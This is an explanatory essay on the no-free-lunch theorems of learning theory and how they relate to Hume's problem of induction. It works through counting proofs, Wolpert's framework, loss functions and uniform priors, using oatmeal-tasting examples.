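# The No-Free-Lunch Theorems and the Problem of Induction

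## Hume's problem and the terms of learning theory

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about the limits of learning from data. Roughly, averaged over every way the unobserved part of the world might turn out, all methods of prediction do only as well as blind guessing. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer 1994) and *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert 1996) proved early versions for machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that make predictions from examples. The name, which Wolpert attributes to the computer scientist David Haussler, alludes to the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch, because a method that does well in some situations does correspondingly badly in others.

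Philosophers took an interest in the theorems because they resemble an argument made in the eighteenth century by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume argued that no reasoning supports induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Whether the theorems restate that argument, strengthen it or concern a different problem depends on the details of both.

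### Hume's argument

The conclusion of an inductive inference goes beyond its data. For example, people who have been nourished by bread of a certain appearance conclude that the next loaf that looks the same will nourish them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes the general pattern as an inference from "all observed instances of A have been B" to "the next instance of A will be B". The premise covers only the loaves already eaten, so it does not logically entail the conclusion about the next one.

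In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked whether people cross this gap by reason. If they do, he held, their reasoning must rely on the principle that cases outside our experience resemble those within it, and that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Philosophers call this principle the uniformity of nature. The question about the loaf thus becomes the question of what argument supports this principle.

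Hume returned to the problem in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which contains the bread example. There he divided all reasoning into demonstrative reasoning, which deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic and geometry, and probable reasoning, which deals with matters of fact and draws on experience. His argument is a dilemma because he thought neither kind could establish that nature is uniform.

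The first horn of Hume's dilemma is demonstration. Nobody can deny what a demonstration proves without contradiction, but there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other respect, but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. As far as anyone knows, such things do not happen, but anyone can conceive them clearly, and for Hume this is enough to show that no demonstration rules them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this horn broadly, to cover all reasoning that does not appeal to observation, not just formal deduction.

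The second horn concerns probable reasoning. According to Hume, every argument from experience already supposes that the future will conform to the past. Inferring that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform for as long as people have watched it is an argument from experience, so it is circular. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023) makes the same point about method, arguing that the past success of induction cannot justify induction because the step from past success to future success is itself an induction.

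Hume considered the reply that bread nourishes because of a hidden constitution, its "secret powers", and that loaves that look the same share that constitution. But experience showed only that past loaves had these powers at the time. Concluding that a similar-looking loaf has them now repeats the original inference, with powers in place of effects. Chemists now know much of what Hume called secret, but the laws of chemistry also rest on past experiments, so the same problem applies to those laws.

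Philosophers dispute how much follows from this argument. Hume did not doubt that people reason inductively, or that they benefit from it, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He explained the practice by custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, the mind expects heat on seeing flame, without any argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two conclusions. The first is that no chain of reasoning leads from the observed loaves to the next. The second is that the inference is unjustified, which requires the further premise that an inference is justified only if there is such a chain of reasoning. Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume held this premise, and read his argument as a claim about how the mind works. Most readers have nevertheless taken it as an argument for scepticism about induction, which is the reading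 that matters for the theorems.

### Proof, reasons and rules

Discussions of induction conflate three separate questions: whether anyone can prove that induction is reliable, whether anyone has any reason to rely on it, and what counts as an inductive rule.

The first horn of Hume's dilemma concerns proof. Someone can expect bread to nourish them while admitting that it might not. A poisonous loaf is conceivable, but that does not by itself exclude a proof that the loaf will very probably nourish. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, therefore state the first horn in a stronger form, that there is no contradiction even in supposing that induction is unlikely to give correct conclusions. If that is right, pure reasoning cannot establish even that induction is likely to give correct conclusions.

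People have reasons for most of their beliefs about the world, even though they can prove almost none of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that, for this reason, the first horn alone is not a sceptical argument. They locate the novelty and force of Hume's reasoning in the second horn, which rules out empirical grounds as well. Only the two horns together lead to the conclusion that there is no rational ground at all for using induction.

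Even then, the conclusion has force only on a certain view of what justification requires. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, adopts a principle from the philosopher Roger White that if a person has considered whether their method is reliable and has no justification for believing that it is, they have no justification for the conclusions they reach with it. Someone who accepts this principle cannot dismiss the lack of an argument for reliability. Other philosophers reject such demands and look for weaker kinds of justification.

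It remains to say what induction is, since the word covers a loose family of rules. "Project the pattern you have seen into the future" does not fix a prediction until someone picks the pattern, a difficulty that Nelson Goodman later sharpened into a "new riddle of induction". Schurz illustrates this with sequences of 0s and 1s. Majority induction predicts whichever outcome has been more frequent so far, and predicts 1 at the start and in a tie. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, this rule is wrong every time, so the opposite rule, which always bets against the majority, is right every time. A defender of induction will object that the alternation is itself a pattern, and that a better inductive rule would count pairs of outcomes and predict that "01" will keep recurring. The rule for pairs does predict the sequence perfectly, but it contradicts majority induction on the same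 data and agrees at every step with a rule that bets against the past.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from data, does not have to settle which rules belong to the family. It admits them all.

### Predicting breakfast

Sterkenburg and Grünwald introduce the theory with a bowl of oatmeal, which is either tasty or not. Before trying it, the eater can check whether it is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. These three features make eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds, and none was tasty. The two kinds left are, say, the hot, bright bowls, one reeking and one not. What should the eater expect of them?

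The six bowls, each with its features and its verdict, are the *training data*. The *target function* is the true assignment of verdicts to all eight kinds. With two possible verdicts for each kind there are 2⁸ or 256 possible target functions, and the training data rule out all but four of them, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. (This supposes that the three features settle the taste completely. Learning theorists also study cases in which the same kind of bowl is tasty on some days and not on others.)

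A *learning algorithm* is any rule that takes training data and returns a prediction for every kind of bowl, whether or not anyone designed it to work. The theorems concern only which predictions go with which data, not how a machine computes them. One learning algorithm answers "not tasty" after a run of bad bowls. Another answers "tasty" after the same run, on the principle that the future will be the opposite of the past, and a third answers "tasty" whatever the data.

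Even tiny problems allow many such rules. If the eater ignores the features and predicts each morning's verdict for three days from the verdicts of the mornings before, there are seven possible records to respond to, counting the empty record on the first morning, and so 2⁷, or 128, algorithms. Most are rules no one would think of using. The definition covers only rules that fix a prediction for every possible body of data. A cook's or a scientist's judgement, to the extent that no such rule captures it, is not a learning algorithm in this sense.

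To compare algorithms one needs a *loss function*, which measures how bad a given prediction is when a given outcome occurs. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Where predictions can be numbers between 0 and 1, the loss may instead be the distance between prediction and outcome, so a forecaster who always answers one half has a loss of exactly one half each time. The choice matters because some no-free-lunch results hold for zero-one loss but fail for other loss functions. The choice of which predictions to count matters just as much. An algorithm can get the six tried bowls right by storing them in memory, so Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, counts only the loss on cases absent from the training data, called the off-training-set error. In the example, those cases are the two hot, bright bowls, which are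 also the ones Hume would have asked about.

### Priors and inductive bias

Bayesian algorithms start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible target functions before any data arrive. When the data rule out some of these functions, the algorithm scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, which the algorithm uses to make predictions.

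Two examples show how much the posterior for the oatmeal depends on the prior. The first prior gives each of the 256 target functions the same probability, 1/256. The second gives a quarter of the probability to "every kind is tasty", a quarter to "no kind is tasty", and spreads the remaining half evenly over the other 254. After six bad bowls, the posteriors over the four target functions that still fit the data are as follows.

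| Hot, bright, reeking | Hot, bright, not reeking | Posterior from the equal prior | Posterior from the prior favouring sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 1/4 | 127/130 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1/4 | 1/130 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1/4 | 1/130 |
| tasty | tasty | 1/4 | 1/130 |

An eater with the second prior is now more than 98 per cent sure that the next untried kind will be bad, while an eater with the equal prior still thinks it as likely to be tasty as bad, just as before the first spoonful. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the general point that someone who starts with equal probabilities for all functions can eliminate those that conflict with the data, but learns nothing about cases outside the data.

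Statisticians call the equal prior "uniform", but it is close to the opposite of what Hume meant by the uniformity of nature. Hume's principle is that untried cases resemble tried ones. Under the uniform prior, tried cases carry no information about untried ones, so a world drawn from it would most likely look like a long series of coin tosses. The second prior, which is not uniform, comes closer to Hume's principle.

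An algorithm's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some predictions about unseen cases over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced a similar definition in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins later broadened it to cover any factor that influences how a learner defines or selects its hypotheses. The word "bias" here does not imply a fault. The second prior above has a bias towards sameness, and an algorithm without a prior still has some bias if it makes definite predictions.

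Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. A function takes the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. A learner sees that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must guess where it takes 0. Nearly everyone guesses 0, on the assumption that the function leaves every number unchanged. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, fits the three observations just as well, and it takes 0 to 9. The preference for the simpler rule may well be sensible, but it comes from the learner and not from the data. A learner with a different preference would treat the same observations as evidence that 0 goes to 9.

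### The link to Hume

Both of the early papers refer to Hume. Schaffer concluded that "methods for induction to unseen cases cannot be justified rigorously", and Wolpert has since described the first theorems, loosely, as a formalisation and elaboration of worries about induction that go back at least to Hume. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, goes further and credits Wolpert and his colleague Bill Macready with making mathematically precise Hume's observation that induction "can never be reliable". This misstates Hume, whose complaint was that no argument shows induction to be reliable, which is compatible with its being very reliable.

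The boldest statement of the connection comes from a philosopher, Schurz (2016), who calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*. Hume left induction without a supporting argument, but did not claim that its rivals would do as well. In Schurz's account of the theorem, clever inductive methods and stupid guessing have the same expected success, so it seems that someone who bets against the past can expect to do as well as anyone else. Schurz does not accept the sceptical conclusion and has worked extensively on a way around it. The theorem also requires that the expectation be "relative to a uniform probability distribution over all possible worlds", a condition that corresponds to nothing in either horn of Hume's dilemma.

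## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems is elementary counting, although Wolpert stated them in language that Schurz, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, calls "hardly understandable for non-mathematicians". Anyone can check the argument on an example with eight possibilities.

### Three mornings of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin with the eater who, on each of three mornings, predicts the verdict, tasty (T) or not (N), from the earlier verdicts. The table shows how many mistakes three algorithms make in each of the 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. The first algorithm always predicts T. The second predicts T on the first morning and then repeats the previous morning's verdict, which is a crude form of induction. The third also starts with T but then predicts the opposite of the previous morning's verdict.

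| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The three columns contain the same numbers in different orders. Each of the three algorithms makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. The same is true of the other 125 algorithms that the problem allows. Every algorithm therefore makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions across the eight histories, an average error of one half, which is the same as for someone who predicts by tossing a coin.

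The algorithms differ only in which histories they predict well. Repeating yesterday's verdict works well on NNN but fails completely on NTN, while always predicting T fails completely on NNN.

### A proof for any number of rounds

Schurz's proof shows why the columns must agree for any number of rounds. For any algorithm that always makes a definite prediction from past outcomes, exactly one history produces a given list of hits and misses. For example, if the list for "same as yesterday" is hit, miss, hit, the history must be TNN. The algorithm predicts T on the first morning, so a hit means that the first verdict is T. It then predicts T again, and a miss means that the second verdict is N. It then predicts N, and a hit means that the third verdict is N.

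The same construction works for every algorithm and every list of hits and misses. At each step the past determines the prediction, and one of the two possible outcomes makes it a hit while the other makes it a miss. For any given algorithm, lists and histories therefore correspond one to one. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) lists of length n with exactly k hits, so exactly C(n, k) of the 2ⁿ histories give the algorithm k hits.

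If every history has the same probability, 1/2ⁿ, the probability of k hits is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, the same as the probability of k heads in n tosses of a fair coin. With ten rounds there are 1,024 histories. Any algorithm gets all ten predictions right in 1 history, exactly nine right in 10 histories, eight in 45 and five in 252. It gets at least eight right in 56 histories, or about 5.5 per cent.

The proof would fail for a method that could see the next outcome. Such a method would always be right, so no history would match a list of predictions that includes a miss. The theorem also covers methods that choose their predictions at random, since using one is equivalent to picking a deterministic algorithm at random. Every deterministic algorithm has the same record across all possible histories, so the random method has that record too.

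So far the result is only a count of histories. Moving from "in as many histories" to "as likely" assumes that all histories are equally probable, and whether that assumption is justified is a separate question. Schurz used the count alone against Roger White, who had tried to justify induction by arguing that the sequences in which it succeeds far outnumber those in which it fails. That claim is false for any single inductive rule that always makes a definite prediction. Majority induction, for example, gets at least eight of ten outcomes right in 56 sequences, and so does the rule that always bets against the majority.

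White might reply that "induction" means the whole family of inductive rules, and that a sequence is friendly if at least one of them succeeds on it. Schurz conjectures that the claim is false on this reading too, at least for rules that look for repeating blocks of outcomes, but found no proof. Even if White were right, it would not help someone who has to make a prediction, because the rules contradict one another and no single method succeeds on every sequence where at least one of them does.

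### Counting target functions

In the other oatmeal problem, the eater has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl and has to predict the remaining two. Ebtekar and colleagues give a general count of the target functions that fit the data in such problems. Suppose there are n cases, each with one of k labels (here k is not the number of hits), and the learner has observed m of them. A function that fits the data can give any label to each of the n − m unseen cases, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. If we fix the label of one unseen case, the other n − m − 1 are still free, so exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions give that case the chosen label.

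This number is the same whichever label one fixes. An algorithm's prediction for the case is therefore right for one in k of the functions that fit the data, whatever the prediction is and however the algorithm arrived at it. In the oatmeal problem, four functions fit, and two of them label the hot, bright, reeking bowl tasty. In the earlier example of a function on the numbers from 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations. About 15 quintillion of these take 0 to 0, and just as many take 0 to 9. Chance performance in that example is therefore one right answer in 19, rather than one in two as in the oatmeal problem.

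How well the algorithm fits the data it has seen makes no difference to how well it predicts new cases, and testing it on reserved data does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who picks functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also passes a check on some reserved cases. Among all the functions that fit both the training data and the reserved cases, every label is still equally common for any further case, so the statistician has no better than an even chance of labeling the next bowl of oatmeal correctly.

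The same count applies to learning from earlier problems which algorithms tend to work, if one treats each whole problem as a case and its target function as the label. An eater might face a long series of oatmeal problems, each with 256 possible target functions, and eventually learn the complete target function in every one. There would still be equally many ways for the series to continue with each of the 256 functions in the next problem. A record of which biases worked in the past is only more data, and the theorem already allows for any amount of data.

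### Wolpert's framework

Wolpert's 1996 theorems generalise all of this. Wolpert (2021) restates them in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, writing f for the target function, d for the training data, and m for the number of observations in d. The hypothesis h is the full set of predictions the algorithm makes after seeing d. The learning algorithm is the conditional distribution P(h | d), the probability that it responds to d with h. A deterministic algorithm gives probability 1 to a single h.

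The framework also includes a distribution P(f) over the target functions the world might produce. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the learner's own prior determines its predictions, so P(f) is tied to P(h | d), which describes how the learner behaves. Wolpert separates the two, so they need not match.

The cost C is the average loss over the cases that serve as a test. If q is a case, π(q) the probability that it comes up, and L the loss function, the off-training-set cost is

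C(f, h, d) = Σ π(q) L(f(q), h(q)) / Σ π(q),

where both sums run only over cases that do not occur in d.

The first theorem concerns P(c | f, m), the probability that an algorithm has cost c when the target is f and it has seen m observations. For every value of c, the sum of these probabilities over all target functions is the same for all learning algorithms. The second theorem concerns P(c | d), the probability of cost c given the learner's particular data d. If P(f) is uniform, this probability is also the same for all algorithms. Non-Bayesian statisticians usually hold the target constant and consider all the data it might have produced, while Bayesians hold the data constant and consider all the targets that might have produced them. Together, the theorems show that under either approach, no algorithm is better than the others without some assumption about the targets.

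Both theorems hold for noisy data, provided the observed labels don't depend on the target's values at unobserved cases. An eater may misjudge a cold bowl, for instance, but the judgement must not depend on how the untried hot, bright bowls would taste. Otherwise the data would contain a direct clue about the unseen cases.

A formula that Wolpert calls the inner product formula shows how the second theorem works. In the simple case where f and h are both definite functions, it reads

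P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) P(f | d) M(f, h),

where the sum runs over all pairs of f and h, and M(f, h) is 1 if h has cost c on the target f and 0 otherwise. Take the two untried bowls and let c be one half, which means one mistake in two. Whatever h is, exactly two of the four remaining targets differ from it on one bowl. If each target has probability 1/4, every hypothesis has the same probability of making one mistake, namely 1/2, and it does not matter how the algorithm distributes its choices over the hypotheses.

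When the probabilities are unequal, the choice of hypothesis does matter. Under the earlier prior that favoured sameness, an algorithm that answers "not tasty" for both bowls has an expected cost of 1/65, and one that answers "tasty" for both has an expected cost of 64/65. In Wolpert's terms, the first algorithm is better "aligned" with the distribution of targets. According to the formula, good learning differs from bad learning only in this fit between the algorithm and the world, but the formula doesn't show how to achieve it.

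Another of Wolpert's theorems compares algorithms under every possible prior P(f) and averages the results uniformly over these priors. If there are only two target functions, a prior is determined by the probability p of the first function, and the average value of p is one half. With more functions, the averaged prior still gives each the same weight, by symmetry, so the algorithms again perform equally well on average. An algorithm that does better than another under some priors must therefore do worse under others. Wolpert considers this the main message of the theorems, but Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that a uniform average over priors is a uniform prior at second order.

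### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert applied the result to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing among algorithms. The user hides part of the data, has each candidate algorithm predict the hidden part from the rest, and keeps the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation does the same but keeps the candidate that makes the most mistakes. For any given list of candidates, each procedure is a rule for turning data into predictions, so both are learning algorithms and the theorems apply to them.

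Suppose there are two candidates in the example of the six bad bowls of oatmeal. One predicts the more common verdict for every untried bowl, and the other predicts the less common verdict. The user hides each tried bowl in turn and tests both candidates' predictions from the other five. The first candidate is right every time and the second is wrong every time. Cross-validation therefore chooses the first, which predicts that both untried bowls are bad, and anti-cross-validation chooses the second, which predicts that both are tasty. Four targets are still possible. Each procedure is right about both bowls in one of them, wrong about both in one, and right about exactly one bowl in the other two.

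Nearly everyone would still choose cross-validation. The theorems imply only that this preference depends on something besides the data and the rules of probability, not that it is a mistake.

### Schaffer's conservation law

Two years before Wolpert's 1996 papers, Schaffer cited Wolpert's earlier work and presented the result as a conservation law. An algorithm's score is how far it does better or worse than chance, so blind guessing scores zero. Under this law, whatever an algorithm gains over chance in some situations, it loses in equal measure in others. With three mornings, chance is 1.5 correct predictions. Every algorithm scores 1.5 above chance in one history, 0.5 above in three, 0.5 below in three and 1.5 below in one, so its scores add up to zero.

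Schaffer called generalisation "a zero-sum enterprise", and Rao and colleagues took up the phrase in their 1995 reply, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They accept that the law is true but think it has little content. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues reduce the law to the observation that an unseen case has two possible labels, and any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. This is a fair description of the proof. The theorems are easy to prove, but they are contentious because they sum over all targets without regard to how probable each one is.

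*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a theorem of the same form for algorithms that search for the best value of a function.

### Why only unseen cases count

Most of learning theory measures error differently from Wolpert. It assumes that training and test cases are all drawn independently from the same distribution, which makes them "independent and identically distributed" (IID). The IID risk of a set of predictions is the probability of a mistake on another case drawn from that distribution, which may be one the learner has already seen. The off-training-set risk is the probability of a mistake given that the learner has not seen the case.

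The theorems do not hold in general for IID risk. Suppose all eight kinds of oatmeal are equally likely to come up and the eater has tried six. One algorithm repeats the known verdicts for those six kinds, while another contradicts all of them. Averaged over the possible targets, both are wrong about the other two kinds half the time. The first algorithm therefore has an average IID risk of 1/8 and the second has one of 7/8. Their average off-training-set risk is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the six kinds already tried.

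Wolpert describes off-training-set error as an analytic tool for distinguishing the ability to go beyond the data from the ability to recall them, not as the one correct measure. Only the ability to go beyond the data is induction in Hume's sense.

Memory is less trivial when the outcomes are partly random. Suppose each kind of oatmeal is tasty on a proportion p of mornings, which the eater does not know. Tasting one bowl then does not settle whether the next bowl of that kind will be tasty, so the eater still has something to learn about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend the theorem to such cases by letting p range uniformly from 0 to 1, independently for each kind. For an untried kind, the prediction "tasty" is wrong with probability 1 − p and "not tasty" with probability p. Averaged over p, both probabilities are one half.

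Even under the theorem's uniform distribution, an eater can learn about one kind by trying it repeatedly. After one tasty bowl, the average value of p for that kind rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the eater cannot carry anything over from one kind to another. IID risk includes performance on kinds already tried, so someone who tests algorithms by it would not see the theorem's result in a small problem with many repetitions.

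In large problems the choice of measure makes little difference, because repetitions are rare. When all cases are equally likely, the expected gap between the two risks is at most the number of observations divided by the number of possible cases, according to a bound that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. Forty yes-or-no features make about 1.1 trillion possible cases, so after a million observations the expected gap is less than one in a million. Switching to IID risk therefore gives critics of the theorems little help, unless the problem is small or a few cases recur often.

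### Loss functions and hedging

The proofs so far have used zero-one loss, which treats all mistakes alike. Wolpert's theorems extend to any *homogeneous* loss function. A loss function is homogeneous if, for each possible amount of loss, every prediction incurs that amount on the same number of outcomes. Zero-one loss with k labels is homogeneous because every prediction has a loss of 0 on one outcome and 1 on the other k − 1. According to Schurz, no other loss function is homogeneous.

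The condition fails when predictions can express degrees of confidence. Suppose the outcome is 1 or 0 and the prediction can be any number between them. The table compares two common loss functions, the distance between prediction and outcome and the square of that distance.

| Prediction | Distance if 1, if 0 | Average | Squared distance if 1, if 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
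| 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither function is homogeneous, since only some predictions can have a loss of exactly 0. But the averages still agree with plain distance, because it is what Schurz calls *weakly homogeneous*, meaning that the losses of a prediction, added up over all possible outcomes, come to the same total for every prediction. A prediction r is at distance r from the outcome 0 and 1 − r from the outcome 1, and these always add up to 1.

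Schurz distinguishes two theorems. If the loss is homogeneous, every method has the same probability of each level of success (the strong theorem). If the loss is only weakly homogeneous, every method has the same average success (the weak theorem). The strong theorem fails for hedged predictions. Over ten rounds, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a success rate of exactly one half in all 1,024 histories, while one who makes definite predictions is right nearly every time in some histories and wrong nearly every time in others.

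The proof of the weak theorem is short. After any sequence of past outcomes, as many histories continue with 1 as with 0, so if all histories are equally probable, the next outcome is 1 with probability one half. A prediction r then has an expected loss of ½(1 − r) + ½r, which is one half for every r. The expected losses add up from round to round, so every method has the same expected total loss.

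White wanted to allow methods that sometimes decline to predict. The weak theorem covers these too, because one can score an abstention as a prediction of 0.5. A cautious version of majority induction, for example, says 0.5 on the first morning and whenever the past verdicts are tied. These are its total losses over three mornings, compared with those of the rule that makes the opposite prediction each time.

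| Histories | Cautious majority rule | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT, NNN | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| TTN, NNT | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TNT, TNN, NTN, NTT | 2 | 1 |

Both rules average 1.5 over the eight histories. The inductive rule scores far above this average in two histories and slightly below it in four, and its opposite does the reverse. Schurz reports the same pattern from a computer simulation with sequences of ten outcomes. More elaborate methods do no better on average. For example, a rule that searches the past for longer and longer repeating patterns has an expected success of one half, the same as simple majority induction.

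Even the weak theorem fails when loss is measured by squared distance. A prediction r has an average squared loss of ¼ + (r − ½)², which is smallest at r = ½. Someone who always predicts 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, while someone who predicts only 0s and 1s loses 0.5 on average. This difference in average performance over all possible histories is a free lunch. *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert 1996), the companion to the paper with the main theorems, examines how algorithms differ before any assumptions about the target.

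This free lunch does not support induction, however. The forecaster who always says 0.5 gains by ignoring the data. Under equal probabilities, moving from 0.5 to a forecast of r in response to past outcomes adds (r − ½)² to the expected loss, whether r is higher or lower than 0.5. After a run of tasty bowls, an inductive forecaster who says 0.9 and a counter-inductive one who says 0.1 both have an expected loss of 0.41. Cautious forecasts therefore do better under squared loss, but learning from the past does no better than betting against it.

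Graded outcomes produce a similar effect without any hedging. If the eater rates oatmeal 1, 2 or 3 and the loss is the distance between prediction and rating, a prediction of 2 has an average loss of 2/3, while a prediction of 1 or 3 has an average loss of 1. The middle guess is better because it is never far from any possible rating, and this advantage again doesn't depend on the data. Schurz points out that Wolpert's form of the theorem does not hold for graded outcomes, and proves a weaker version that does.

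### Comparing two algorithms case by case

The theorems compare algorithms' records over all histories and leave open how two algorithms compare within a single history. Schurz infers from the strong theorem that, for any two methods with definite predictions, each does better than the other in the same number of sequences. This does not follow, and the table of three mornings contains a counterexample. "Always T" makes fewer mistakes than "same as yesterday" in three histories (TNT, NTT and NTN) and more in only two (TNN and NNN).

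The totals balance because "always T" makes one fewer mistake in each of the three histories where it does better, while "same as yesterday" makes one fewer in TNN and two fewer in NNN. Wolpert's wording is more guarded than Schurz's. He puts "as many" in quotation marks in the 1996 paper, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a fuller statement in which Wolpert says that the situations have to be "appropriately weighted".

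The same two algorithms also differ in their worst cases. "Same as yesterday" sometimes makes two fewer mistakes than "always T", but never makes more than one extra. Wolpert calls this kind of difference a *head-to-head minimax distinction* and emphasises that it is compatible with the theorems. Two algorithms with the same distribution of costs over all targets may have equal costs on every target, or one may do well exactly where the other does badly. One may also be far better on a few targets while the other is slightly better on many, as with the cautious majority rule and its opposite.

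Wolpert and Schurz disagree about whether such differences are a reason to prefer one method to another. Schurz's answer to Hume, meta-induction, depends on these differences.

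## The assumption that every possible world counts equally

Nobody disputes the counting behind the theorems. Most critics attack the step that gives every history the same probability. Equal weights can look like the natural choice for someone who knows nothing, and Ebtekar and colleagues introduce them as the starting point of a statistician who wants to avoid inductive bias. But Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, calls people who start this way "strongly biased", because they are certain before seeing any data that the world is irregular.

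### Two uniform priors

Suppose the eater records ten mornings, writing 1 for a tasty bowl and 0 for a bad one. A *state-uniform prior* gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024.

A *frequency-uniform prior* assigns equal probability to each possible total number of tasty mornings. There are eleven possible totals, from none to ten, so each gets 1/11. The prior then divides that probability equally among the sequences with that total. Only one sequence contains ten 1s, so it gets the full 1/11. Ten sequences contain nine 1s, so each gets 1/110.

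Now suppose the first nine mornings were all tasty. Only two sequences are still possible.

| | State-uniform prior | Frequency-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nine 1s, then 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| Nine 1s, then 0 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 |
| Probability that the tenth outcome is 1 | 1/2 | 10/11 |

The two eaters have the same data and update by the same rules of probability, but their priors are uniform over different things. As a result, one learns a great deal from the nine mornings while the other learns nothing.

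The figure of 10/11 comes from a general rule. After k tasty mornings out of n, the probability that the next one is tasty is (k + 1)/(n + 2) under the frequency-uniform prior, as Schurz notes in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. For infinite sequences, the prior is uniform over the limiting frequency, which is the proportion of 1s that the sequence approaches as it continues. This is equivalent to tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

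Under the state-uniform prior the answer is always 1/2, and a thousand tasty mornings would not change it.

### A prior that rules out learning

Logicians knew about this property long before machine learning existed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace it at least to the mathematician George Boole, who in 1854 discussed drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back. Boole wrote that if every ball is as likely to be black as white, past experience "does not in this case affect future experience". This is exactly true only for an unlimited number of balls, because the same ball may be drawn twice from a finite bag. In a bag of ten, one white draw raises the probability that the next is white from 1/2 to 11/20, and the effect shrinks toward zero as the bag grows.

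The philosopher Rudolf Carnap encountered the same prior when he tried to construct a logic of induction, in which a mathematical function would measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One candidate, c† ("c-dagger"), gave every complete description of the world equal initial weight. Carnap rejected it in 1950 because using it would amount to resolving "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". His alternative, c*, agrees with Laplace's rule when there are two possible outcomes.

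Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalisation of Carnap's result. This is accurate for sequence prediction, where the weak theorem follows in a few lines once the next outcome always has probability 1/2. Carnap took the result as a reason to give up the prior, but some later readers have taken it as a reason to doubt the algorithms.

Rao, Gordon and Spears sided with Carnap in their reply to Schaffer, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*. They argued that an average over all targets that ignores how probable they are is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe", where learning is impossible by definition. They proposed measuring *expected generalisation performance* instead, which weights an algorithm's result on each target by that target's probability. This quantity is zero for every algorithm only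 if the probabilities have certain symmetries, and they saw no a priori reason to expect such symmetries in our universe.

Someone with a state-uniform prior takes a lot for granted about long sequences. Before the first of 100 mornings, this person is about 96 per cent sure that between 40 and 60 of them will be tasty. Someone with a frequency-uniform prior gives the same range a probability of only about 21 per cent. Schurz points out that, for infinite sequences, someone with the state-uniform prior is certain that the limiting frequency of 1s is exactly one half and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

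The law of large numbers accounts for the first certainty. The second holds because each complete infinite sequence has probability zero and all computer programs can be put in a single numbered list, so the probabilities of the sequences they generate add up to zero. Each sequence has probability zero because its first n outcomes have probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The person has therefore ruled out "every bowl is tasty", "good and bad bowls alternate" and every other exact law that a computer could follow.

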